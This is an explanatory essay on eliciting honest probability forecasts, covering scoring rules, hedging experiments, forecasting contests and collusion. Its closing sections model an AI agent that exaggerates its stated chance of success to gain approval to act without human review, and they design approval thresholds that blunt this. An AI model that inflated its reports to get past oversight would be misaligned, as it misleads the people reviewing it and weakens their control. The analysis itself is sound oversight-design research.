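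A second possibility is that people struggle with compound lotteries, which here means combining the chance of each urn with the chance of winning given that urn. With the calculator, which does this for them, false reports for chances other than one half fell from 52.8% to 39.8%. With no numbers at all, they fell to 20.3%. Danz and colleagues therefore estimate that 38% of the false reports come from the task itself, 25% from trouble with compound lotteries, and 37% from something else about the incentives. The split is rough, and the 25% is probably too low, because some students may have ignored or misunderstood the calculator, and it helped students who did well on a test of careful reasoning the most.

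The remaining part looks like hedging. Suppose a student knows that the chance of red is 0.8. If she reports 0.7, her chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. This lowers her overall chance of winning, because red is four times as likely, but a student who forgets that sees a 15-point gain against a 5-point loss. The temptation is even greater near certainty. Reporting 0.89 when the chance of red is 0.99 raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and lowers it by only about 1 point if it is red. Some students described this reasoning themselves. One had noticed that a report of 50% wins three times out of four whichever urn the computer picks, and mostly reported 50%.

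To test whether the incentives alone would produce this behaviour, Danz and colleagues removed the forecasting. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, with the same chances of winning as the reports from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. People chose a pair twice, knowing that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% the first time and 30% the second. At 20%, 50.6% of people chose a pair too close to the one for a 50% report, and 19.8% erred in the opposite direction. At 30%, the figures were 38.3% and 18.5%. So in both decisions, most people did not choose the pair that the theory says everyone should want, although we should expect more mistakes than in the urn task because they had no advice about which pair was best.

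Small misreports also cost little, because the expected loss grows with the square of the error. Reporting 0.7 when the chance is 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which is worth 8 cents. A misreport of average size costs about 22 cents. But weak incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because they were equally weak for the students who saw no numbers and misreported half as often. More likely, people discover that they want to hedge only when they see the table, and the small penalty lets them do so.

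### Does payment help online?

A flat fee may work as well as a proper rule. Sonnemans and Offerman tested this in a second experiment. Subjects estimated how much of a wheel of fortune was blue, and could ask for up to 20 time-consuming spins to improve each estimate. Those paid a flat fee worked about as hard as those paid by a quadratic rule, and their estimates were about as good.

*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared three methods with 470 American participants from an online labour market. One group received a flat fee, another was paid by the binarized rule, and the third was paid by a mechanism that goes back to Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant reports the probability that a statement is true, and the computer draws a number W from 0 to 100. If her report is at least W, she wins a bonus when the statement is true. If it is lower, she gets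 a lottery ticket with a W% chance of the same bonus. An honest report always gives her the option with the better chance of winning. A misreport lowers that chance by half as much as it would under the binarized rule, so the incentive for precision is even weaker.

| | Flat fee | Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct reports of known probabilities | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
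| Average error, percentage points | 11.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Perceived difficulty, out of 5 | 2.43 | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| Average time, seconds | 703 | 880 | 907 |

The differences in accuracy between the payment methods were not significant. Numeracy mattered far more. People who did poorly on a short probability quiz were about 43 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer. The complicated methods did seem to help participants without a college degree, who were more accurate under both than under the flat fee.

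The binarized rule did better on questions where people had to form an opinion, such as whether West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy. Participants on that rule were 8.5 percentage points less likely than those on a flat fee to answer exactly 50%, and 8.8 points more likely to lean towards the truth. The same rule led to more answers of 50% in the Pittsburgh study, but the two results may be compatible. Burdea and Woon knew of that work and deliberately gave few figures, so their version was closer to the Pittsburgh version with only a description. People on a flat fee may also answer 50% because they did not bother to think.

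A newer study, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), found that the binarized rule led to larger errors than asking people for the probability without rewarding accuracy. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, but by less. A summary from the authors' research network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that people with good numeracy largely avoided the extra errors under that mechanism but not under the binarized rule.

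These studies mostly asked about dice, coins and similar devices, where nobody has a reason to lie and the answer takes little work. They show that payment does not make people better at arithmetic, but it could still help when a forecaster would rather hide her opinion or needs days of research to form one. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared unpaid answers with five payment methods in a simple two-player game. The five methods did about equally well, and beliefs stated under each of them predicted people's own choices in the game better than unpaid answers did.

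### Choosing a method

For a single survey or experiment, the evidence supports telling people truthfully that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, describing the rule briefly, and leaving out the table of payments. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice because the incentives are supposed to encourage honest reports, yet here they work best when people cannot see them. The advice also does not work for professional forecasters, who will learn how the rule pays from their own results. In the version with feedback, misreporting reached the full-information level within four rounds.

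A client can also ask an easier question. Danz and colleagues suggest that many researchers need to know only the most likely outcome, or whether the probability is above some threshold, rather than an exact probability. To learn whether it is above 0.3, the client can offer a choice between $8 if the event happens and a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of $8. A forecaster who believes 0.8 would lower her chance of winning by 50 percentage points if she chose the ticket. Under the binarized rule, shading her report to 0.7 would lower it by 1 point. The loss from choosing wrongly is small only for people whose beliefs are close to the threshold.

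When the exact number matters, the client can test the method before relying on it. Danz and colleagues recommend asking people questions with known answers and telling only some of them the details of the incentives. If those who see the details are less accurate, the rule is not eliciting honest reports from these people, even if it is proper in theory.

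## What changes when forecasters compete for a prize or collude?

A proper rule no longer guarantees honest reports when forecasters care about beating each other, or when they can agree on their reports in advance. Competitors often do best by exaggerating, and colluders can earn more by hiding their disagreements.

Suppose two forecasters predict one event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes the probability is 0.6 and knows that her rival will report 0.7. If she reports 0.6, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 40% chance. If she reports just above 0.7, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has a 60% chance. This lie worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.01. Even if she received her score as well as the prize, she would lie for any prize worth more than about 0.05, a twentieth of the gap between the best and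 worst possible scores.

The rival can respond by reporting a higher probability, and the two will overtake each other until both report 1. If a coin toss settles ties, neither then wants to change her report, because a lower one would win only if the event did not happen. Both forecasters therefore tell the client that the event is certain, although one believes its probability is 0.6 and the other 0.7.

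In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. They found that these forecasters typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, so well-calibrated people can look overconfident. A client who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it. The correction works less well if the forecasters care only about the prize, because in the example the client learns only that both forecasters believe the probability is above one half.

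Exaggeration can sometimes help the client. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) showed that, under one common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of strategic reports is more accurate than one of honest reports. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues reply in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

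### A lottery for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest cannot be strictly incentive compatible if it picks its winner without using chance. When there is one event and the rivals' reports are fixed, a report either always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it does not. There are infinitely many possible reports but only these four results, so many reports must do equally well. The same argument works for any finite number of events.

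Their solution is to let the scores determine each forecaster's chance of winning. For n forecasters and one event, the organiser:

1. gives each report a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (q − y)²;
2. subtracts the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's own score;
3. divides the difference by n and adds it to 1/n, which gives that forecaster's chance of winning;
4. draws the winner using these chances.

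The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of competing for a prize with an example. An event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1.

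| Forecaster | Score if it happens / does not | Chance if highest score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 0.99 / 0.19 | 50% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 0.19 / 0.99 | 50% | 30.7% |

In the ordinary contest, Alice can raise her chance of winning to 50% only by reporting more than 0.9 or less than 0.1. In the lottery, a report of 1 would reduce her chance to 30.3%. She cannot change the others' scores, so her chance is a constant plus a third of her own score, and she maximises it by reporting honestly. As in the binarized rule, there is only one prize, so her attitude to risk makes no difference.

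Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would reward dishonest reports. If two forecasters both report 0.8, their scores add up to 1.92 if the event happens and only 0.72 if it does not. An extra point of score therefore adds a larger share of the prize when the unlikely outcome occurs, so both would shift their reports towards that outcome.

The best forecaster often loses the lottery. With one event and n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, or 2% when there are 100 forecasters. Averaging each forecaster's chances over many events preserves the incentive to report honestly, even if the events are related, but the limit is still 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which draws a winner for each event and gives the prize to the forecaster with the most wins. If the events are independent and the forecasters believe they are, honest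 reporting is still optimal, and the chance of selecting the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

When a lottery draws one winner per event, the best forecaster's lead tends to grow slowly. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 others who are always certain and always wrong. She has a 2% chance of winning each draw, and each of the others has just under 1%. After 100 events she expects two wins, but at least one of the others will probably have four or more. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number of events needed to pick a strong forecaster reliably grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues had only shown that n² log n was enough.

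### Nearly honest contests

Frongillo and colleagues found a contest that needs fewer events if the organiser will accept slightly dishonest reports. It makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small positive number. Because η is small, the chance of winning changes almost linearly with the score for any one event, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. For η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

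The number of events needed now grows only with log n, as in an ordinary contest with honest forecasters, but the constants are large. The table applies the proven bounds to a field of 442, the number who entered a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle. It gives the number of events needed for a 95% chance of choosing someone whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

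| Contest | Number of events that is certainly enough |
|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 1,800 |
| Nearly honest lottery, η = 0.0025 | 196,000 |
| Lottery for each event, most wins | 2.3 million |

Fewer events may be enough in practice, since these bounds cover the worst case. Still, the Kaggle contest covered a 68-team knockout basketball tournament, which has only 67 games, although contestants had to forecast all 2,278 possible pairings. With η = 0.0025 and 67 games, a contestant whose average score was better than a rival's by 0.1 would be only about 2% more likely to win. Raising η to 0.025 would make her about 18% more likely to win, but forecasters might then misreport by up to 0.1.

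This may be why contest organisers have not adopted either lottery. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had used one, and thought the randomness was an important reason. Their own mechanism has no lottery. It scores each forecaster against a weighted combination of the other forecasters' reports, with weights that fit the outcomes of the other questions. A forecaster who gives 0.06 to an event with a true probability of 0.05 then loses little if it happens. On real forecasting data, the mechanism's scores predicted performance on new questions better than the usual scores did. Srinivasan and colleagues have not directly proved that honest reporting is optimal under this mechanism.

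### Related events

These guarantees assume independent events, but the same swing in opinion can decide many elections. If all the events in a contest must turn out the same way, a thousand of them provide no more information about the forecasters than one. Even if the outcomes vary, a contest with many events can be equivalent to one with very few independent events. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a probability of 1/4 or 3/4 is chosen at random, with equal chance, and then used for every event. Before anyone knows which was chosen, the correct forecast for each event is 1/2. But over a long contest, a forecaster who always reports the chosen probability, whether by luck or not, will almost certainly score better than one who always reports 1/2.

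Frongillo and colleagues extended the nearly honest lottery to cases where the dependence between events is limited. Each event may depend strongly on the others in its block of up to b events, but all the events outside the block together may shift its probability only slightly. In an American election, the blocks might be the states. The bound on the number of events then grows with b², so blocks of ten multiply it by a hundred. If the events in each block were perfect copies of each other, the contest would have one effective event per block, which suggests multiplying by only ten. The 2023 paper doesn't show whether the larger factor is necessary.

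### Do many questions make contestants honest?

Organisers who keep the usual contest format often hope that luck will matter less over many questions, so forecasters will have little reason to lie. The statistician David Aldous wrote in 2019 that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'" In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) tested this belief mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how well matched the contestants are.

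In their counterexample, one contestant is far ahead. Each event has one outcome with a probability of 0.9, and only she knows which. Her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. If she reports 0.9 for the likely outcomes, she beats them when more than 70% of those outcomes occur, but if she reports 0.7, more than 60% is enough. Reporting 0.7 therefore protects her lead, although it lowers her expected score. Monroe and colleagues proved that if her rivals are nearly honest, moving her reports halfway towards theirs is better for her than any nearly honest report, however many more events the contest has.

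The result gives little indication of how much she gains. With 32 events, she needs 23 of the likely outcomes to occur if she is honest and 20 if she hedges. Hedging therefore lowers her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. A contestant who found hedging even slightly troublesome might not bother, but one who hedges distorts every forecast by 0.2.

Two well-matched contestants will both report almost honestly if each is unsure what the other will report and thinks her own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. The difference between their total scores on the other events then has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. Near its middle, an extra point raises a contestant's chance of winning by almost the same amount whether she is slightly ahead or slightly behind, so she does best to aim for the highest expected score. The largest possible misreport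 is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of events, so sixteen times as many events would halve it. But if one contestant is even slightly more skilled, a long enough contest will put her far ahead, and this result will no longer apply.

Monroe and colleagues conjecture that when a contest has many entrants, as most do, even good forecasters exaggerate, because each must beat the luckiest of the others and so benefits from a more variable score. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since those who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport. They also conjecture that the contest would still usually pick one of the best forecasters. It might therefore suit a company that wants to hire the winner, but not a client who wants to use the forecasts, since those may be exaggerated.

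Andrew Landgraf, the statistician who won the 2017 Kaggle contest, openly described choosing his submission to improve his chance of winning. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely forecasts, then simulated the tournament 10,000 times to find the submission most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview excerpted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that his honest forecasts would have had a 15% chance of a top-five place, compared with 25% for the optimised submission. The 25% includes the benefit of a second entry, so we can't attribute the whole gain to misreporting. It also comes from his own model, though he found that the actual fifth-place score was close to the model's prediction.

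### How colluders earn more

Paying each forecaster her own score removes the contest, but forecasters can still cooperate at the client's expense. Suppose one believes an event has a probability of 0.3 and another believes it is 0.7. If both report honestly, one scores −0.09 and the other −0.49, for a total of −0.58 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, each scores −0.25, for a total of −0.50. They can agree in advance to share the extra 0.08 so that both are certain to gain.

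Simon French noticed in 1985 that forecasters can collude to guarantee themselves a higher total score than honest reports would earn. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage and prove that it is possible under every strictly proper rule with a smooth curve G whenever the colluders disagree. Each honest report corresponds to a tangent to G, and the average of these tangents is a straight line below the curve. Some report q between the colluders' beliefs has a tangent parallel to this line. The tangent at q touches the curve, so it lies above the line, and the gap is the same everywhere because the two are parallel. If everyone reports q, the group therefore gains the same amount over honest reporting whether or not the event happens.

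Under the Brier score, the colluders' shared report q is the average of their beliefs, and their combined gain is the sum of the squared distances between each belief and q. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 give nine times the gain of 0.4 and 0.6. Under the logarithmic score, the colluders average their log odds. If they believe 0.1 and 0.5, both should report 0.25, and their combined gain is 0.22 nats whether or not the event occurs.

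The client can't assume that a shared report is the average belief. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, any common report from 0.546 to 0.637 guarantees them a higher total payment than honest reporting. Collusion also hides how much the experts disagree and which of them is most accurate.

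Agreements like this are fragile without enforcement. If one forecaster keeps her promise to report 0.5, the other still expects a higher score from reporting honestly. An intermediary could avoid this problem by collecting honest forecasts privately, paying each forecaster her usual score, submitting q for all of them and keeping the profit. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, add that clients often put forecasters into small groups to share information, which also gives the forecasters a chance to collude.

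### Payments that resist collusion

Paying each forecaster her score minus the average of the others' scores prevents the whole group from gaining together, because the payments always sum to zero. But Chun and Shachter showed that some members can still gain by colluding. If two forecasters who believe 0.3 and 0.7 both report 0.5 and a third does not join them, the two together gain 0.04 at the third's expense. The prize lottery of Witkowski and colleagues uses the same comparison, so the two colluders could raise their combined chance of winning by about 1.3 percentage points.

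Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper scheme that prevents forecasters from colluding for a sure gain, as long as no report is too close to 0 or 1. But they estimated that with five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, payments might have to be as large as 10¹³. Scaling the payments down would leave forecasters with almost nothing to gain from honesty when the average report is near one half.

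Neyman and Roughgarden removed the restriction on reports. With m forecasters, they pay each one

B(own report) − (m − 1)² B(average of the others' reports) + αA.

Here B is the Brier score in the form 1 − 2(q − y)², A is the probability that the others' average gave to the actual outcome, and α can be any negative constant. The last two terms do not depend on the forecaster's own report, so reporting honestly is still her best individual choice.

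To see why two colluders can't make a sure profit, suppose they report q₁ and q₂ and an outsider reports r. If the event does not happen, the squares of q₁ and q₂ cancel, and apart from the α terms the pair receives

4r(q₁ + q₂) + 4r² − 6.

Only the sum of their reports matters, so they gain nothing by changing 0.3 and 0.7 to two reports of 0.5, which leaves the sum at 1. Raising the sum increases their payment if the event does not happen and lowers it if the event happens. The α terms keep this true even when r is 0 or 1.

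The colluders may still find a gamble they both like. Suppose they put the event's probability at 0.3 and 0.4, the outsider reports 0.6, and α is close to zero. If both colluders report 1, their total payment rises from −2.88 to 0.24 when the event does not happen, and falls from −3.28 to −5.36 when it does. Both think the event is unlikely, so the first expects their total payment to rise by 1.56 and the second expects it to rise by 1.04. Neyman and Roughgarden call this expected arbitrage, and leave open whether any strictly proper scheme can prevent it.

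Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes pairing forecasters at random and paying each one her score minus her partner's. The proof covers colluders who are paired with each other, but not those whose partners are outsiders. Suppose two of four forecasters believe 0.3 and 0.7, and both report 0.5. They have a one-in-three chance of being partners, in which case they neither gain nor lose together. Otherwise they gain a combined 0.08, whatever the outcome of the event. They therefore expect to gain about 0.053 and can't lose, so this scheme does not prevent even ordinary arbitrage.

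## What if the forecaster gains from the decision that the report triggers?

A forecaster who gains from a decision will often distort her report to bring it about, even under a strictly proper rule. If the receiver knows how much the forecaster gains, they can make her honest by deducting that amount from her payment. If they can't do this, they may still make the right decisions by allowing for her exaggeration, but her reports will not be honest.

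*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and hire a banquet hall otherwise. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and may get a small kickback if the mayor hires it. In Boutilier's model, her total payoff is her score plus the value to her of the mayor's decision.

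Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster 100(1 − (q − y)²) dollars, where q is her reported chance of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The mayor hires the hall if q is at least 0.5, and the forecaster then gets a $4 kickback. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.35, reporting 0.5 lowers her expected payment by 100 × 0.15², or $2.25, but earns her the $4. She gains by reporting 0.5 whenever her belief is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the mayor hires the hall on many days when the park would have been the better choice.

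### A stake that rises with the report

Other decisions change gradually with the report. Suppose head office sets a division's budget in proportion to the manager's reported probability that a new product will succeed. Let λ be the value to her, in units of the score, of the budget increase from raising the report from 0 to 1. She then chooses the report q that maximises λq − D(p, q).

As q rises above p, the expected loss D grows at the rate (q − p)G″(q), while the stake grows at the rate λ. At her best report the two rates are equal, so

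q = p + λ/G″(q).

For a small stake, the forecaster's best report is about p + λ/G″(p). In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove a general version in which λ is the slope of the stake at the honest report.

Under the Brier score, G″ is 2 everywhere, so the manager always reports λ/2 more than she believes. If λ is 0.1, she adds 0.05, gaining 0.005 from the budget and losing 0.0025 in expected score. Under the logarithmic score with the same λ, she adds about 0.025 to a belief of 0.5 but only about 0.001 to a belief of 0.01.

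Head office can undo this distortion if it knows λ. Under the Brier score, it subtracts 0.05 from each report. The correction fails only for reports of 1, which could come from any belief above 0.95.

### Deducting the stake

The mayor can remove the forecaster's incentive to lie by deducting $4 from her payment whenever he hires the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so her total payoff is just her score, and she does best by reporting honestly.

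In general, let b(d, y) be the value to her of decision d when the outcome is y. If her report q leads to decision d, the receiver pays

S(q, y) − b(d, y),

where S is a proper score. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The payment and the stake together must reward honest reporting, so their sum must be a proper score, and subtracting the stake gives the formula.

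The receiver must also persuade the forecaster to take part. If she expects the deductions to exceed her score, she will refuse unless forced. Even a positive expected payment may not be enough, because she may think the mayor will hire the hall anyway if she says nothing. To ensure that she takes part, her expected total payoff must be at least the value of her favourite decision, whatever her belief. The cheapest such rule pays her $4 when the mayor uses the park and nothing when he hires the hall. It is proper but not strictly proper, because she ends up with $4 whatever she reports.

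Such payments can be as large as the difference between what she gains from the decision she likes most and the one she likes least, so they make sense only if the decision matters more to the receiver than to her. Boutilier advises choosing forecasters whose interests are small or close to the receiver's own.

The mayor doesn't have to reveal his threshold in advance. He can promise to deduct the kickback if he hires the hall, provided the forecaster can check afterwards what he did. But he must know how large the kickback is. Suppose he knows only that it is between $3 and $4, and deducts $3. If it is $4, she still gains $1 when he hires the hall, so she reports 0.5 for any belief between 0.4 and 0.5.

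Boutilier gives a general limit on such misreports. If the receiver knows each stake to within δ and G″ is at least m everywhere, no report is more than √(4δ/m) from the belief. The limit falls to √(2δ/m) if the receiver always uses the same point in the range, such as the lower end. With δ = 1 and m = 200, this second limit is the 0.1 in the example. The mayor also loses little from these misreports, because near his threshold the park and the hall are almost equally good. Boutilier therefore suggests giving G the most curvature near the receiver's thresholds, especially where the loss from a wrong decision would grow quickly.

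He also suggests that a receiver who is unsure of the stake could get honest reports by choosing partly at random, so that the chance of each decision changes smoothly with the report. The formula for small stakes shows that this can't make reports exactly honest when G is smooth. More curvature in G reduces the distortion, but the distortion is zero only where the remaining stake doesn't change with the report.

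### Forecasters who can bring about the event

The score itself can give a forecaster a stake in the outcome. Suppose an employee reports a probability of 0.9 that a project will finish late. Under the Brier score, she gets −0.01 if it is late and −0.81 if it is on time, so delaying a project that would have finished on time raises her score by 0.8.

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied forecasters who can change the outcome after reporting. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never rewards actions that harm the principal, the person paying for the forecast.

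For a yes/no event, the curve G shows when this problem arises. Subtracting one payment formula from the other gives

S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) = G′(q).

If the event is bad for the principal, the slope of G must therefore never be positive. Under the Brier score the slope is 2q − 1, so any report above one half gives the forecaster a reason to cause the event. Subtracting 1 from the payment if the event happens changes the slope to 2q − 2, which is never positive. The employee's best report stays the same, but after reporting 0.9 she now gets −1.01 if the project is late and −0.81 if it is on time.

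This protection becomes expensive with many forecasters. In a common kind of prediction market, forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast. Each receives the score for her own forecast and pays the score for the one she replaced, so the organiser pays only for the last forecast. But if any forecaster could delay the project, the organiser must reward each of them separately when it finishes on time. Shi and colleagues proved that, compared with a mechanism that ignores this problem, the worst-case cost of a principal-aligned mechanism grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Boutilier found a similar linear cost when the forecasters have a stake in the decision.

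A forecast can also change the outcome just because people hear it, even if the forecaster has no stake and takes no action. The next section covers this case.

### Where to set the bar for approval

Lovén and Tarkoma apply Boutilier's model to an AI agent that asks for permission to act without human review. The agent believes that its action will succeed with probability p, but it may report a different probability, q. A proper scoring rule scores the report, and the receiver grants permission with probability a(q). The receiver can choose only the approval rule a, because the agent's training or an outside standard has already fixed the scoring rule and the receiver can't charge the agent for approval.

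Suppose a successful action is worth 6 to the receiver, a failed one −4, and a refusal 0. If the agent believes the action will succeed with probability p, the expected value of approval to the receiver is 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.4), so the receiver wants to approve when p is above 0.4. The agent values approval at 0.09 in units of the Brier score, whether or not the action succeeds.

The obvious rule is to approve every report of at least 0.4. But an agent with a lower belief can report 0.4 at an expected cost of (0.4 − p)², which is less than 0.09 whenever p is above 0.1. This bar therefore lets through every belief above 0.1. A bar at 0.7 works much better:

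| Belief | Right decision | Report and decision, bar at 0.4 | Report and decision, bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Refuse | 0.05, refuse | 0.05, refuse |
| 0.2 | Refuse | 0.4, approve | 0.2, refuse |
| 0.5 | Approve | 0.5, approve | 0.7, approve |
| 0.8 | Approve | 0.8, approve | 0.8, approve |

If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the receiver earns an average of 1.35 per request with a bar at 0.4 and 1.80 with a bar at 0.7. No approval rule can do better than 1.80, because with the bar at 0.7 the receiver approves exactly those requests for which the forecaster's belief is above 0.4.

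To find this bar, consider an agent whose belief is exactly 0.4. The receiver wants it to be indifferent between reporting honestly and exaggerating enough to get approval, so the expected loss from exaggerating must equal the value of approval:

D(0.4, q) = (q − 0.4)² = 0.09.

The solution above 0.4 is q = 0.7. An agent with a belief below 0.4 would lose more than 0.09 by reporting 0.7, so it reports honestly and the receiver refuses. An agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 would lose less than 0.09, so it reports 0.7. It doesn't report a higher number, because it would lose more and gain nothing extra. Agents with beliefs above 0.7 get approval by reporting honestly.

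The same argument works for any strictly proper rule with a smooth G. For a fixed report q, the slope of D(p, q) in p is G′(p) − G′(q), which is negative when p is below q. The further a forecaster's belief is below q, the more expected score they lose by reporting q. So if the bar is set to make a forecaster at the threshold belief indifferent about reaching it, only forecasters with higher beliefs will strictly prefer to do so.

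Lovén and Tarkoma call 0.7 the reserve report and contrast it with the reserve price in an auction. A seller's best reserve price depends on how much buyers are likely to be willing to pay. The reserve report depends only on the scoring rule, the receiver's threshold and the value of approval to the agent, so the receiver doesn't need to know which beliefs are common.

The right bar depends on the scoring rule. Under a logarithmic score, if the agent values approval at 0.09 nats, the reserve report is about 0.61. A bar of 0.7 would then wrongly block approval when the agent's belief is between 0.4 and about 0.5.

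### Why approval cannot rise in a straight line

No linear rule can separate the beliefs correctly, even though a receiver might prefer to raise the chance of approval steadily with the report. If a rule gives a report below 0.4 any chance of approval, an agent with that belief can report it honestly, without penalty, and sometimes get approval. So a perfect rule must give zero chance of approval to every report from 0 to 0.4. A straight line that is zero over this range is zero everywhere, so a linear rule that met this condition would approve nobody.

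Any rule that responds to the report also makes some agents dishonest. To see why, suppose everyone reports honestly. Switching from p to q must not benefit an agent with belief p, so

a(q) − a(p) ≤ (q − p)²/0.09.

We can go from any report to any other in n equal steps. Each step can raise the chance of approval by at most 1/(0.09n²), so together they can raise it by at most 1/(0.09n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Approval must therefore be equally likely for every report, so the reports can't help the receiver decide whom to approve. The receiver's own best rule makes the reports dishonest, which is why Lovén and Tarkoma call the miscalibration endogenous in their title. They use "calibrated" for what we have called honest.

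Approval can still rise gradually if it follows a curve. Lovén and Tarkoma's "ramp" gives no approval up to 0.4, approval with probability (q − 0.4)²/0.09 between 0.4 and 0.7, and certain approval from 0.7. For a report on the curved part, the agent's payoff from approval minus its expected loss of score is

(q − 0.4)² − (q − p)² = (p − 0.4)(2q − p − 0.4).

If p is above 0.4, this rises with q, so the agent reports 0.7 unless its belief is already higher. If p is below 0.4, it is negative, so the agent reports honestly. The decisions are the same as with a sharp threshold at 0.7. Only an agent with a belief of exactly 0.4 could do equally well by reporting a value on the curved part.

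Approval can become more likely gradually and still lead to the right decisions if its probability never falls as the report rises, stays at or below this ramp, and reaches 1 at a report of 0.7. A straight segment can meet these conditions if it is at least as steep as the end of the ramp, where the slope is 2 × 0.3/0.09, or 20/3. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the critical slope. At this slope, the probability of approval starts rising from zero at a report of 0.55 and reaches 1 at 0.7.

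A less steep rule that reaches 1 at 0.7 is above the ramp just before 0.7, so some agents with beliefs below 0.4 gain by exaggerating. A less steep rule that stays below the ramp reaches 1 only after 0.7, and some agents with beliefs just above 0.4 accept less than certain approval.

The receiver loses little from these mistakes, because they affect beliefs close to 0.4, where the receiver is nearly indifferent between the decisions. For slopes just below the critical slope, the loss is proportional to the cube of the shortfall. If all beliefs are equally common, Lovén and Tarkoma's formula gives a loss of less than 0.02% of the receiver's 1.80 for a rule 10% less steep than the critical slope, and about 3.5% for a rule half as steep as the critical slope.

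### When approval is worth too much

An agent with a belief of 0.4 incurs its largest expected penalty, D(0.4, 1) = 0.36, by reporting that success is certain. If approval is worth more than this to the agent, no approval threshold will deter it from reporting high enough to be approved. For example, if approval is worth 0.5, then even when the receiver approves only reports of 1, every agent with a belief above about 0.29 will report 1.

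Lovén and Tarkoma propose a rule under which the receiver approves reports of 1 with probability 0.36/0.5, or 72%, and refuses all other reports. The chance of approval is then worth 0.36 to the agent, so only agents with beliefs above 0.4 report 1. However, the receiver also refuses 28% of the requests they want to approve.

They proved that this is the best rule among those that refuse almost all beliefs below 0.4, and left open whether a rule that approves some of these beliefs could do better. In this example, if all beliefs are equally common, approving every report of 1 does better. The receiver earns 1.74 per request that way, compared with 1.30 from approving 72% of those reports. The extra approvals are mostly good, and the bad ones come from beliefs not far below 0.4. Partial approval would be more attractive if most requests came from agents with beliefs just below the threshold.

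The logarithmic score avoids this problem as long as someone can impose its penalties, which have no limit.

### What can go wrong with the reserve report

The receiver has to know how much the agent values approval relative to its score. If approval is really worth 0.16, a receiver who sets the bar at 0.7 approves whenever the agent's belief is above 0.3. If it is worth 0.04, the receiver rejects beliefs up to 0.5. When all beliefs are equally likely, either mistake reduces the receiver's expected payoff of 1.80 by less than 3%.

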